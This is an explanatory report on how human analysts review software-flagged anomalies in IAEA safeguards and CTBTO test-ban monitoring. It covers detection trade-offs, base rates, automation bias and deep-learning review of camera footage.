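# Human review of AI-flagged anomalies in nuclear monitoring

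## What is monitored, who reviews it, and where software enters

International nuclear monitoring checks whether states keep their promises not to turn civil nuclear material into weapons and not to test nuclear explosives. Cameras, satellites and listening stations produce more data than the staff can examine closely, so software sorts it first. The software flags some events as unusual, or ranks all of them, and a human analyst judges the events it has put forward. That analyst may be an inspector reviewing camera footage, a specialist in satellite images or a scientist reading seismic traces. Sorting the data this way saves a great deal of labour, but it also determines which data nobody looks at, often without anyone making that decision case by case.

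### Nuclear safeguards

*IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* (Madden, 2026) defines safeguards as technical measures to verify that nuclear material in peaceful activities does not go into nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, applies them in 192 states. Most of these states have a comprehensive agreement, which requires them to declare all their nuclear material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) lists what the agency tries to detect in states with such an agreement: diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. At declared facilities, inspectors can measure, count, seal and film. The search for undeclared activity elsewhere is open-ended and relies heavily on satellite images, trade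 data and scientific publications.

The agency's "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal weapon components: 7 to 10 days for plutonium already in metal form, one to three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched uranium. Reviewing footage two months after it was recorded may be soon enough for a store of fresh reactor fuel, but it is too late for a plutonium store.

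The European Union has a second inspectorate. The European Commission, acting for the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom, founded in 1957), keeps the regional accounts of nuclear material and carries out its own safeguards. Under a 1992 arrangement, the Commission and the IAEA use common equipment, schedule inspections jointly and share data, while the IAEA keeps its ability to verify independently.

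Analysts look for different things in different types of data. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei explain in *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology* that inspectors use camera footage to verify that nobody has had undeclared access to the material or misused the facility. Much of the work is matching events to the operator's declarations. For example, a transport flask that leaves a spent-fuel pond should correspond to a declared transfer. Satellite analysts check whether buildings and activity on the ground agree with the state's declarations, follow changes at known sites and look for undeclared sites.

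A state that diverts nuclear material will try to make the diversion look ordinary. The IAEA's examples of concealment include tampering with cameras or seals, falsifying records, borrowing material from another plant for an inspection, and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. Such concealment makes deliberate diversion, the most important thing to detect, harder to find with software that flags unusual activity.

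### Test-ban monitoring

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, but its preparatory commission, the CTBTO, already operates the monitoring network. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases. The treaty provides for 321 stations, including 60 infrasound stations, of which the CTBTO had installed and certified 49 by the start of 2017 (Mialle, Brown and Arora, 2019, *Advances in Operational Processing at the International Data Centre*).

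The data flow in near real time to that data centre in Vienna. Software there detects signals at each station and combines those from several stations into events, each with an estimated time and place. Analysts check and correct this automatic list before the centre issues its final bulletin. They check whether each event's signals came from one source or only happened to fit together, and whether the location is right. They also look for events that the signals support but the software missed.

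Very little of what the centre's analysts review relates to nuclear weapons. Mialle and colleagues mention infrasound from the Chelyabinsk meteor of February 2013, volcanic eruptions and controlled explosions, alongside the underground tests that North Korea announced. The analysts do not decide whether an event was a nuclear test, since the treaty leaves the final judgement to its member states.

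### How much there is to review

In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reported these figures from a video the agency showed at the symposium. Earlier counts were similar. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei give over 1,300 cameras for 2021, and the IAEA counted just over 3,000 field verifications in 2024.

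The burden of review depends on how much each instrument produces. If every camera took one picture every five minutes, for example, each would produce about 105,000 pictures a year, and the whole network some 147 million. A person looking at one picture a second through a working year of 1,600 hours would get through fewer than six million. Reviewing them all would therefore take about 25 people working full time, and nearly all the pictures would show a room in which nothing happens. A shorter interval would multiply the number of pictures. By contrast, specialists can study 2,800 satellite images one by one, though each may cover a large area. The volume of open-source material, such as news reports and scientific papers, has no natural limit.

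Safeguards monitoring uses software at several points. In the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the Director General reported progress in using machine learning to collect and process information, wider production of automatic monitoring alerts, and the authorisation of deep-learning review of camera images at seven facilities in Canada.

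### From sensor to conclusion

Suppose, for example, that a camera above a reactor's spent-fuel pond records a crane lifting a transport flask out of the water. The camera adds a digital authentication code to the recording so that the agency can tell the image is genuine. Review software later scores each stretch of footage for signs of a flask or other activity. This stretch scores above the alert threshold, so the software flags it for an analyst. If it had scored below the threshold, it would not have been flagged, and the analyst might never have opened it.

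The analyst opens the footage, recognises a flask and looks for it in the operator's records. Usually the records show a declared transfer at that hour, and the analyst takes it no further. The flask's appearance is still a relevant event, because the monitoring exists to account for every such movement, declared or not. If the analyst finds no matching transfer, there is a discrepancy, the IAEA's term for an inconsistency within the operator's records, between those records and the state's reports, or between the paperwork and what inspectors or surveillance equipment observed.

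The agency next asks the state for an explanation. The operator may have entered the wrong date, and a corrected record may resolve the discrepancy. The agency also sends the state a formal report on each inspection, usually within 60 days, listing any discrepancies and whether it has resolved them. If the explanation is not satisfactory, inspectors can return to the pond to count and measure the fuel. Footage of a flask does not prove that fuel is missing, and under the agency's rules, only verification of the material itself finally resolves an anomaly indicated by cameras or seals.

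Unresolved issues go to a State evaluation group, a team in the agency's safeguards department that weighs all the information about one country. Internal committees review the group's findings, and the Director General reports the year's conclusions to the Board of Governors, a group of member states. The most favourable of these, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities. For 2025, the agency drew this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others (EU statement to the Board, 2026).

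The analyst, the operator, the state, the evaluation group and the committees can each correct a wrong flag along this route. If a flask is never flagged, none of them reviews it, and it is discovered only if a seal, a measurement or some other independent source reveals it.

### What counts as an anomaly

In statistics, an anomaly, or outlier, is a value far outside the expected range. The IAEA advises examining the circumstances before rejecting one, since it may be a recording mistake, and warns that discarding unexplained outliers can make the data look less variable than they are.

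At the end of each accounting period, a plant that handles nuclear material compares its records with a physical inventory. Because measurements are never exact, the difference, called material unaccounted for, is seldom zero. The agency usually treats it as statistically significant when it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero. Suppose measurement errors at a plutonium plant are normally distributed and give the difference a standard deviation of 2 kg. With limits at three standard deviations, or 6 kg, a false alarm occurs about 0.27% of the time when nothing is missing. If someone removes 8 kg, the difference will still fall within those limits in about 16% of cases. Tightening the limits to 4 kg reduces missed losses of that size to about 2% but raises the false alarm rate to about 4.6%.

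In safeguards, "anomaly" also has a narrower, official meaning. The IAEA defines it as an unusual observable condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or another issue that frustrates or restricts the agency's ability to draw a conclusion about a state. Its examples include a significant inventory difference, signs of tampering with equipment, unreported changes to a facility's design, and refusal of access to a place that inspectors have a right to visit. A refusal of access is not an outlier in any dataset. A ranked list includes only the data that arrived, so reviewers have to learn of a missing inspection or a failed camera some other way, such as from the equipment's own health reports.

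According to *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, an older technical report written to assist the agency, anomalies and discrepancies normally have innocent causes, and the resolution process is meant to establish which of them matter.

A violation is a legal breach of a state's obligations under its safeguards agreement. The agency calls this non-compliance, and the Board, not an analyst, makes the formal finding. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Director General reported that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for undeclared nuclear material and activities at three locations, which the agency judged to have been part of an undeclared programme that ran until the early 2000s. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, some two decades after the programme ended. France,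 Germany, the UK and the United States recalled this decision a year later in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

The agency may also reach no finding, which neither clears a state nor accuses it of diversion. The IAEA (2026) reported to its Board that it had written to Iran in January 2026, saying that without declarations, reports and access it would be unable to conclude that no diversion had taken place.

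### Terms for right and wrong calls

The following terms recur throughout. Most of the examples return to the camera above the pond.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | A relevant event that the software flags and the analyst recognises | The software flags a flask leaving the pond, and the inspector recognises it |
| Miss | A relevant event that the software does not flag (software miss) or the analyst does not recognise (analyst miss) | Poor light keeps the flask's score low; or the flag appears and the inspector takes the flask for a maintenance trolley |
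| False alarm | A flag on an event that is not relevant | A lamp fails above the pond, and the software flags the change in light |
| Base rate | The share of all events that are relevant | 20 flask movements among 10,000 stretches of activity: 0.2% |
| Automation bias | The tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search and judgement | An inspector stops looking at the footage between flags |
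| Omission error | Failing to notice something because the software did not flag it | A second flask crosses the unflagged footage, in plain view, and the inspector passes over it |
| Commission error | Accepting a wrong flag or a wrong label | The software labels an explosion an earthquake, and the analyst agrees although the traces on the screen point the other way |

The review misses any anomaly that the software fails to flag or the analyst fails to recognise. If software flags 90 of 100 flask movements and the analyst recognises nine in ten of those, the review catches 81. Testing the software alone would give a figure of 90, which overstates how many the full review detects. The IAEA treats detection in field sampling similarly, combining the chance of selecting a defective item with the chance of identifying the defect once someone measures it.

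When the agency tests nuclear accounts, it generally sets the false alarm probability at a small value such as 1%. This is the chance that an account with nothing missing will trigger an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. Among 10,000 accounts with nothing missing, a test set at 1% produces about 100 false alarms. If there is also one real diversion, at most one alarm in about 101 is correct.

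Overreliance, or automation bias, occurs when an analyst accepts the software's result, including the absence of a flag, even though available evidence would have shown it to be wrong. Some misses have other causes. If steam hid the flask from the camera, no reviewer could have found it in that footage, with or without software.

### Flagging and recommending

Software can flag an event and leave the analyst to work out what happened, or it can also suggest an explanation with a label such as "declared transfer" or "earthquake". Checking a label is quicker than working out an explanation from scratch. But labels can also lead to commission errors, in which the analyst accepts a wrong label, because accepting one takes a single click while rejecting it requires a justification.

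Published accounts of the IAEA's software mostly describe flagging and sorting. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei present AI as support for human decisions, and the IAEA describes software that collects open-source items for a safeguards analyst to validate. The test-ban data centre's software goes further by automatically listing proposed events, each linking certain signals to one source at a given time and place. The analyst starts from these proposals instead of the raw traces.

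When analysts review only events above the alert threshold, the software in effect decides that all other events are irrelevant, and no person checks that decision. This is true even though an agency may sincerely describe the software as an aid to attention. A ranked list has the same effect with a less visible cut-off, because analysts work from the top down and leave unreviewed whatever they haven't reached by the end of the working day.

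## Deciding how much to flag

Software that sorts monitoring data usually gives each event an anomaly score, a number that rises with how unusual the event looks. Someone has to decide how high the score must be before an analyst opens the event. A low cut-off creates more work, most of it on false alarms, while a high one leaves more relevant events unflagged.

### From a score to a ranked list

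In *Detecting Anomalies in Safeguards Surveillance Data* (2019), Gastelum, Smith and Hamel of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States used a neural network to predict each camera picture from the ones before it. The software subtracts the prediction from the actual picture to give each pixel an error score. The team scored whole pictures by the sum of these errors, the largest error, or the number of pixels whose error exceeded a set level. Sorting by any of these scores ranks the pictures, though each may produce a different order.

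In a trial by Gastelum and colleagues, the network's total score rose when staff lowered a container into a pool, which an inspector would want to see, but also when a strobe light flashed. The first picture scored high only because the network had little history to predict from. The researchers warned that what the network treats as an anomaly might not be one for safeguards.

An agency can review every event that scores above a fixed threshold, or it can set a fixed review budget, such as the top 100 events each week. A threshold lets the workload vary, while a budget fixes the workload but lets the lowest reviewed score vary. In a quiet week, the hundredth event may be a flicker of light. During refuelling, when cranes and people are constantly moving, an event that would have ranked twentieth in the quiet week may rank three hundredth and go unreviewed. A state that knew about the budget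 could choose a busy week for a diversion. Managers who use a budget should therefore record the lowest score reviewed each week, because that was the threshold in practice.

Moving the cut-off down the list can only add flags, so recall, the share of relevant events that the software flags, rises or stays the same. Precision, the share of flags that are relevant, usually falls.

### Known objects and unusual behaviour

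Developers train supervised detectors on examples that people have labelled. In *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*, Thomas, Passerini and colleagues (2021) labelled 2,384 images from 23 cameras in five nuclear facilities and trained a detector on about 1,900 of them to find spent-fuel casks. On 475 random test images, the detector reached a mean average precision of 92.9%. This measure summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, so it does not give the recall at any particular one. The result is good for casks and rooms like those in the collection, but it does not show how the detector would perform in an unfamiliar facility.

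In *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026) train a separate small classifier for each camera and area of interest, because the relevant objects and activities vary so much between facilities. This deals with differences between rooms, but each classifier still finds only the kind of thing someone chose to label.

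A supervised detector can fail almost completely on anomalies unlike those it was trained on. Shoman and Honnold (2022), in *The Power of Priors*, simulated a uranium enrichment plant and three ways of removing material from it. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. A detector trained on the easiest pattern of loss scored 0.99 on that pattern, but only 0.02 and 0.00 on the other two. Training on deliberately unrealistic, randomised losses instead raised the scores on those two patterns to 0.60 and 0.57, but lowered the score on the easiest pattern to 0.41.

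Unsupervised detectors need no examples of wrongdoing because developers train them on normal behaviour and the software flags departures from it. This suits safeguards, where it can be impossible to supply examples of every credible way to lose material (Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues, 2021, *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards*). In *A Deep Learning Method For Spatio-temporal Detection Of Atypical Activity*, Smith, Hannasch and colleagues (2021) staged unusual activities in front of safeguards cameras, and an unsupervised detector identified the activities.

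Slow changes are harder to find. Shoman and colleagues simulated a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. Their neural networks predicted measurements around the plant, and a second algorithm classed the prediction errors as normal or off-normal. The system raised an alarm when enough recent hours were off-normal, for example 30 out of 50. When someone removes material gradually, each hour's change is hard to distinguish from ordinary measurement error, so fewer hours are classed as off-normal. A loss that produces 27 off-normal hours on average, instead of 30, triggers far fewer alarms.

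Innocent changes at the plant also disrupted the networks' predictions. The errors did not return to their earlier level after a temporary disturbance, and the networks needed retraining after a lasting change such as a failed sensor. The method outperformed the standard statistical test only with ample training data, an optimal threshold and no such disturbances. Shoman and Honnold later concluded that unsupervised methods would probably do worse than existing nuclear accounting in most cases.

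Regular retraining lets a detector adapt to changes at a site, but it may also cause the software to treat a real signal as normal. Jones, Bandstra and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, describe a mobile radiation detector that updates its estimate of background radiation every ten minutes, using recent readings that raised no alarm. A source too weak to trigger an alarm can enter this estimate and make similar sources harder to detect later. To reduce the risk, the software also excludes readings just before and after each alarm, but this safeguard does not apply to a source that never triggers one.

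Supervised and unsupervised detectors work best together. A supervised detector can find the declared casks that inspectors have to match with records, and an unsupervised one has some chance of flagging something nobody thought to label.

### Precision and the base rate

Suppose software scores 10,000 events, of which 5 are relevant. Its recall is 95% and its false-alarm rate, the share of irrelevant events it flags, is 1%. On average it flags 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 relevant events and 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95 irrelevant ones. The analyst receives about 105 flags, with a precision of 4.75 ÷ 104.7, or about 4.5%. More than 95% of the flags are false alarms, although the software classifies about 99% of all events correctly.

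In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f:

precision = r·b ÷ [r·b + f·(1 − b)]

The table varies the base rate first and then the threshold. The recall and false-alarm rates for the stricter and looser thresholds are illustrative, because the trade-off between recall and false alarms differs by detector.

| Case | Relevant events in 10,000 | Recall | False-alarm rate | True flags (average) | False alarms | Precision |
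|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 95% | 1% | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% |
| Higher base rate | 50 | 95% | 1% | 47.5 | 100 | 32% |
| Much higher base rate | 500 | 95% | 1% | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| Stricter threshold | 5 | 80% | 0.1% | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Looser threshold | 5 | 99% | 5% | 4.95 | 500 | 1% |

When relevant events are rare, better recall hardly improves precision. Even perfect recall would raise precision only from 4.5% to 4.8%. To make half the flags correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about twentyfold, to just under 0.05%.

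The base rate also depends on what the agency counts as relevant. With 20 flask movements in 10,000 events, as in the earlier spent-fuel example, precision would be 16%. If only undeclared movements counted, and one occurred in every million events, the same software would produce more than 10,000 false alarms for each true flag.

For this reason, precision measured on a test set with many anomalies can be very misleading. Kgolobe, Bokov and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles*, looked for badly inserted measuring wires at a South African research reactor. They trained a separate detector for each of four positions in the core, where experts had judged between 16 and 31 of 92 operating cycles abnormal. Precision ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 and recall from 0.50 to 0.73. One detector had both the highest precision and the highest recall. At its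 position, 27% of cycles were abnormal, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 3.4%. At the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would be about 1% on a stream with 5 relevant events in 10,000.

A review can be sound even when precision is low. If each event takes two minutes to check, 105 flags take three and a half hours, while all 10,000 events would take 333 hours. Whether this saving is worthwhile depends on how many relevant events the analyst and the software find together.

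### What software and analyst detect together

A relevant event can reach the analyst in two ways. The software flags it with probability r, and the analyst then recognises it with probability h1. Otherwise, with probability 1 − r, it falls into the unflagged remainder. If analysts still review a randomly chosen share s of that remainder, and recognise a relevant event there with probability h0, the overall detection rate is:

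D = r·h1 + (1 − r)·s·h0

When analysts review only flagged events, the second term is zero and D is r × h1. With recall (r) of 95% and a 95% chance (h1) of recognising a flagged relevant event, D is about 90%. This beats an unaided analyst who reviews everything and recognises 80% of the relevant events. Reviewing only flags is worse than unaided review if r is below 0.80 ÷ h1, which is about 84% when h1 is 95% and 89% when h1 is 90%. If h1 is below 80%, reviewing only flags is worse even with perfect recall.

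Reviewing part of the remainder changes this little. Suppose h0 is 65%. In the example of 10,000 events, reading a tenth of the remainder means opening about 990 more events, over nine times as many as the software flagged. This raises D by about 0.3 percentage points. A sample of this size is more useful for estimating what the software misses than for catching it. Reading the whole remainder helps much more when recall is poor, and would lower the break-even recall from 84% to 50%, but it saves no labour.

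An experiment by Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, gives some idea of realistic values. Participants searched images for a letter T among similar shapes. Without help, they judged 80.2% of all images correctly but found only about 74% of the targets. The 74% figure corresponds to unaided detection in the formula. Other participants used simulated software that drew a box around each supposed target. They were almost always right when the software was right. When the software left a target unmarked, whether or not it boxed another shape instead, they were right less than 70% of the time. The participants were not inspectors, and 60% of the images contained a target, so these figures don't show how well safeguards analysts perform. But they do suggest that h0 can be lower than the unaided rate, and that an agency should measure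 it instead of assuming that analysts search just as well when the software has not flagged an event.

In practice h0 may be lower still, because the events that software misses are probably harder than average for people to spot. Poor light or a partly hidden flask, for example, may cause both the software and the person to miss an event. Matzen and colleagues used simulated software to keep such differences out of their results.

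The comparison with full review is also fair only if full review is possible. An agency that has the staff to examine only 30% of its footage, and recognises 80% of the relevant events in it, detects 24% of events overall. Reviewing only flags would detect more even with recall as low as 26%, assuming that h1 is 95% and the staff can review every flag. Poor software can therefore improve detection at an overstretched agency while reducing it at one that used to review everything.

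### The cost of each error

In decision theory, the best threshold depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Let M be the loss from a miss, F the loss from a false alarm and p the probability that an event is relevant. Flagging is worthwhile when p·M is greater than (1 − p)·F, or equivalently, when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M). If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should flag anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being relevant.

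For the three thresholds in the table that have 5 relevant events, the strict one misses 1 relevant event on average and produces 10 false alarms, the starting point misses 0.25 and produces 100, and the loose one misses 0.05 and produces 500. If we count only the software's errors, the strict threshold does the least harm when a miss is less than about 120 times as bad as a false alarm. The starting point does the least harm between 120 and about 2,000 times, and the loose threshold does above that. An agency can choose between these settings without knowing the exact ratio, but it must know which range the ratio is in.

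Matzen and colleagues note that airport security and medical imaging tolerate false alarms to avoid missing something critical, while too many false tornado warnings can make the public less likely to heed the next one. In verification, the harm from either kind of error is hard to estimate even roughly. Missing a declared flask transfer may only leave a gap in the records, while missing a diversion of plutonium could help a state build a bomb, yet the detector may give both events the same score. The harm from a miss also depends on whether a seal or a later measurement would reveal the loss in time. Because monitoring is partly a deterrent, a higher threshold might also encourage a diversion that would not otherwise have happened.

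A false alarm does more harm the further it is escalated. An analyst may dismiss it in two minutes, but a mistaken query to a government uses up diplomatic goodwill, and an unfounded public accusation could do lasting damage. These harms also affect different parties, who have reason to disagree about them. An inspectorate can reduce the conflict by setting a low threshold for showing an event to an analyst and a much higher standard of evidence for approaching the state. Matzen and colleagues found that people correct false alarms more easily than misses, which is another reason to set a low threshold at the first stage.

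The formula also requires a probability, but an anomaly score is not a probability. Converting scores into probabilities requires a record of past relevant events, and confirmed diversions are too rare to provide that record.

### Working to an alarm budget

Because the costs are so uncertain, many designers instead set a false-alarm rate that staff can handle. Jones and colleagues give one false alarm per eight hours as a practical limit for radiation searches. Their detector makes one decision a second, so the limit allows a false-alarm probability of about 0.000035 per decision. To keep false alarms down, they also made the software less sensitive to naturally occurring radioactive material, including natural uranium. That may be sensible when searching a city for dangerous sources, but it would suit safeguards badly because natural uranium is a starting material for both enrichment and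 plutonium production.

The same arithmetic applies to cameras. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 147,000 false alarms a year on the 147 million pictures in the earlier example. Reviewing them at one minute each would occupy about one and a half people full time.

How often a system detects losses depends on its alarm rule as well as its false-alarm limit. In the simulated plutonium plant, Shoman and colleagues set the false-alarm probability at 5%, a common regulatory figure, and found several alarm rules that met it. The choice of rule made a 23% difference to how often the system detected the most abrupt loss.

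Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors at false-alarm rates that a control room might have enough staff to handle. The detectors, all trained only on undisturbed data, included classical statistical methods, neural networks, and methods that model how sensors depend on or cause changes in one another. Blakely added artificial disturbances, designed to resemble cyberattacks, to recorded data from a simulated chemical process (53 channels) and a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium (143 channels). A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day and 1% means about 29.

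The table shows the share of disturbed readings flagged by the best classical method and the best neural network at the 0.1% limit. It covers the seven disturbances that Blakely could apply to both processes, each at the second of four severity levels.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real loop | Neural, simulator | Neural, real loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
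| Small changes imitating an operator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Linked sensors moved together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Loss of sensor precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The neural networks did far worse on the real loop than on the simulator for most disturbances. The classical methods performed similarly on both except on oscillating flow, where detection fell from 1.00 to 0.06. These figures are the share of readings flagged, not the share of disturbances detected, so a detector that flags 10% of the readings during a long attack might still alert the staff. But no detector flagged the replayed readings on either process at this limit. Replayed data are normal data from another time, so software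 trained to find departures from normal is poorly suited to detecting them. Safeguards cameras face the same threat from looped footage, and protection against it has to come mainly from measures such as authentication codes.

Even good detectors missed certain kinds of anomaly. One classical method measured sudden changes between readings, so it could not detect a constant offset, and it ranked a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one. Other classical methods, which measured the level of the readings, detected the frozen sensor easily. Two detectors that measure different things may therefore be more useful than two that score equally well on average.

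The real loop ran almost entirely in a steady state, and Blakely expects that neural networks might do better at plants that often start up, shut down or change over. The disturbances did not adapt to the detectors, whereas a determined adversary's would. Blakely also set the thresholds on the detectors' training data, so false alarms could be more frequent in use. Because the simulator and the loop represent different processes, the study cannot show how much of the gap comes from simulation itself.

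Detectors that ranked high on the simulator also tended to rank high on the real loop, but about 22% of pairs reversed order at the 0.1% limit, and the overall association was not reliably significant. A simulator can help an agency shortlist detectors, but the agency needs data from the facility to set the alert threshold and estimate recall.

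## Reviewing safeguards footage, satellite images and open sources

Safeguards agencies have taken automatic flagging furthest in reviewing camera footage. The IAEA and Euratom now use trained detectors to sort images at some facilities, and developers have reported results for these detectors. Software also helps analysts review satellite images and open-source documents, but there is far less evidence of how much work it saves them.

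### How inspectors review camera footage

A safeguards camera usually takes still pictures at a set interval, which has to be short enough that nobody could move a relevant object through the scene between two pictures. If a crane needs half an hour to lift a cask (transport flask) out of a pond and carry it away, a camera with a five-minute interval takes about six pictures of the movement.

The inspector loads the pictures from the period under review, and software screens them first. *Using Deep Machine Learning to Conduct Object-Based Identification and Motion Detection* (Cui, Gastelum and colleagues, 2018) lists three functions of the older software. One finds black images, which may mean a lamp failed or someone covered the lens. Another finds gaps in the sequence. The third, scene-change detection, compares successive pictures and marks those that differ by more than a set amount.

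Scene-change detection cannot distinguish a cask from a person carrying a ladder. Much of the footage from a working reactor hall shows movement from daily operations that involve no object of interest. The older software could not filter out these scenes, so inspectors looked through all the footage, whether they were making a general check, looking for a particular event or investigating something that another instrument had recorded. When they found a relevant movement, they compared it with the operator's declaration and entered the result in a report.

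IAEA inspectors told Cui and colleagues that footage of spent fuel transfers from ponds to dry storage was among the most time-consuming to review. A single transfer can last one to two weeks. The cask passes from one camera's view to another's while people, cranes and other containers move around it. Inspectors are under pressure to finish the review.

Thomas and colleagues reported in 2021 that, at some facilities, inspectors spent an average of multiple person-days on each month of footage. If the figure were three days, one facility would take 36 days a year. An inspector with 200 working days could cover five such facilities, with little time for anything else.

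### Deep learning in the IAEA's review software

*Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) describes the software that replaced GARS, which was in use for more than two decades. NGSR synchronizes footage from several cameras so that an inspector can follow a cask from one view to the next. It also detects motion better, saves half-finished reviews and produces a more informative report. Inspectors who tried it before its release expected it to shorten reviews significantly.

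That judgement came from users, without a timed comparison, before the IAEA added deep learning. If an agency compared review times under GARS with those under today's NGSR, it would credit the detector with time saved by synchronised playback.

Work on the detector began in the laboratory. The IAEA was concerned about the confidentiality of real footage, so Cui and colleagues labelled about 650 of their own pictures of drums and other containers, some of which stood in for casks. Their detector reached a mean average precision of about 81% in a hall for packaging radioactive waste. The score depended partly on how precisely people had outlined objects in the labelled pictures, because a detection counts as correct only if the software's box fits the labelled one closely enough. A loose box can lower the score even if an inspector would see the cask at once.

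The 2021 test by Thomas and colleagues scored 92.9% and was a large step forward because its images came from real facilities. The team got nearly as good a result with fewer training images, which means less work when inspectors have to do the labelling.

Both scores measure performance on single pictures, but an inspector needs to find events. Suppose a detector recognises a cask in 80% of pictures, and the cask's movement appears in six pictures. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing it in all six would be 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. But whatever hides the cask in one picture, such as poor light or a crane blocking the view, probably hides it in the next one too. If the errors always occurred together, the detector would miss 20% of movements. The true miss rate could be anywhere between these two figures, so an agency has to measure recall for events directly.

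*Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) reports early success in using a recurrent neural network, which processes pictures in sequence, to indicate when a cask entered or left a pool. A single picture of a cask at the water's edge does not show which way it is moving, and the direction helps an inspector judge whether the cask is likely to contain fuel.

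The same team found that inspectors might have to wait a long time while NGSR ran these algorithms. They proposed that IAEA computers process remotely transmitted footage as it arrived at headquarters, so the results would be ready when an inspector opened the review.

*Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) puts this into practice for CANDU power plants. Operators refuel these Canadian-designed reactors while they are running, which produces a steady flow of spent fuel. Neural networks on dedicated servers look for casks moving from the ponds to dry storage. NGSR then flags these events for the inspector and can create a report template prefilled with a list of predefined activities. The inspector still has to analyse and interpret the events.

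The template saves typing, but it changes the inspector's job from writing an account to checking one. Activities missing from the predefined list will not appear in the template, so the inspector has to notice and add them.

Thomas and colleagues reported that the networks' detection accuracy in tests was "far superior" to that of motion detection. This could mean that the networks found more casks, raised fewer false alarms, or both. Suppose 20 of 1,000 events are cask movements. Motion detection that flags all 1,000 finds every cask but classifies only 2% of events correctly. A neural network that flags 18 of the casks and 10 other events classifies 98.8% correctly, but misses two casks that motion detection would have flagged for the inspector. An agency replacing motion detection with a neural network therefore needs to compare the share of casks each method finds separately from the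 false alarms each raises.

Outside the seven Canadian facilities where the IAEA has authorised deep-learning review, the agency can process footage in advance only if it is sent to headquarters electronically, because images stored in a camera can't be collected until the next visit. The IAEA reported in 2025 that it had approved routine remote transmission at light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

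Remote transmission can also allow earlier detection. In *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review*, Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira (2022) note that a growing number of facilities require analysis in real or near-real time, which is difficult when inspectors have to review images from hundreds of cameras. For a plutonium store, where a delay of days is serious, earlier flags may matter more than any labour saved.

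### The Next Generation Model Trainer

A cask detector can work at many plants if they use similar casks. But facilities differ, and developers seldom have enough labelled images for each type. Scientists at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, have tried several ways to address this shortage. In laboratory experiments, Wolfart and colleagues combined pretrained models with synthetic images and a small number of real ones.

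The JRC then moved to having inspectors train the software themselves. In *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review*, Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues (2023) point out that an inspectorate cannot send sensitive footage to an outside company for labelling. They propose a workflow in which the inspector reviews footage, labels it and adjusts the model in the same program, which gives the inspector control over what the model learns. The Next Generation Model Trainer, which Casado-Coscolla and colleagues presented in 2026, follows the same approach.

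For each camera and area of interest, the tool combines two models. A large vision model, already trained on other images, converts each picture into a list of numbers that describes its content. A small classifier uses those numbers to decide whether the activity of interest is present. In its simplest form, such a classifier calculates

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the list of numbers, p is the estimated probability that the activity is present, and w and b are the values that the classifier learns. Because training changes only the small classifier, it needs far fewer labelled pictures than training a whole vision model would.

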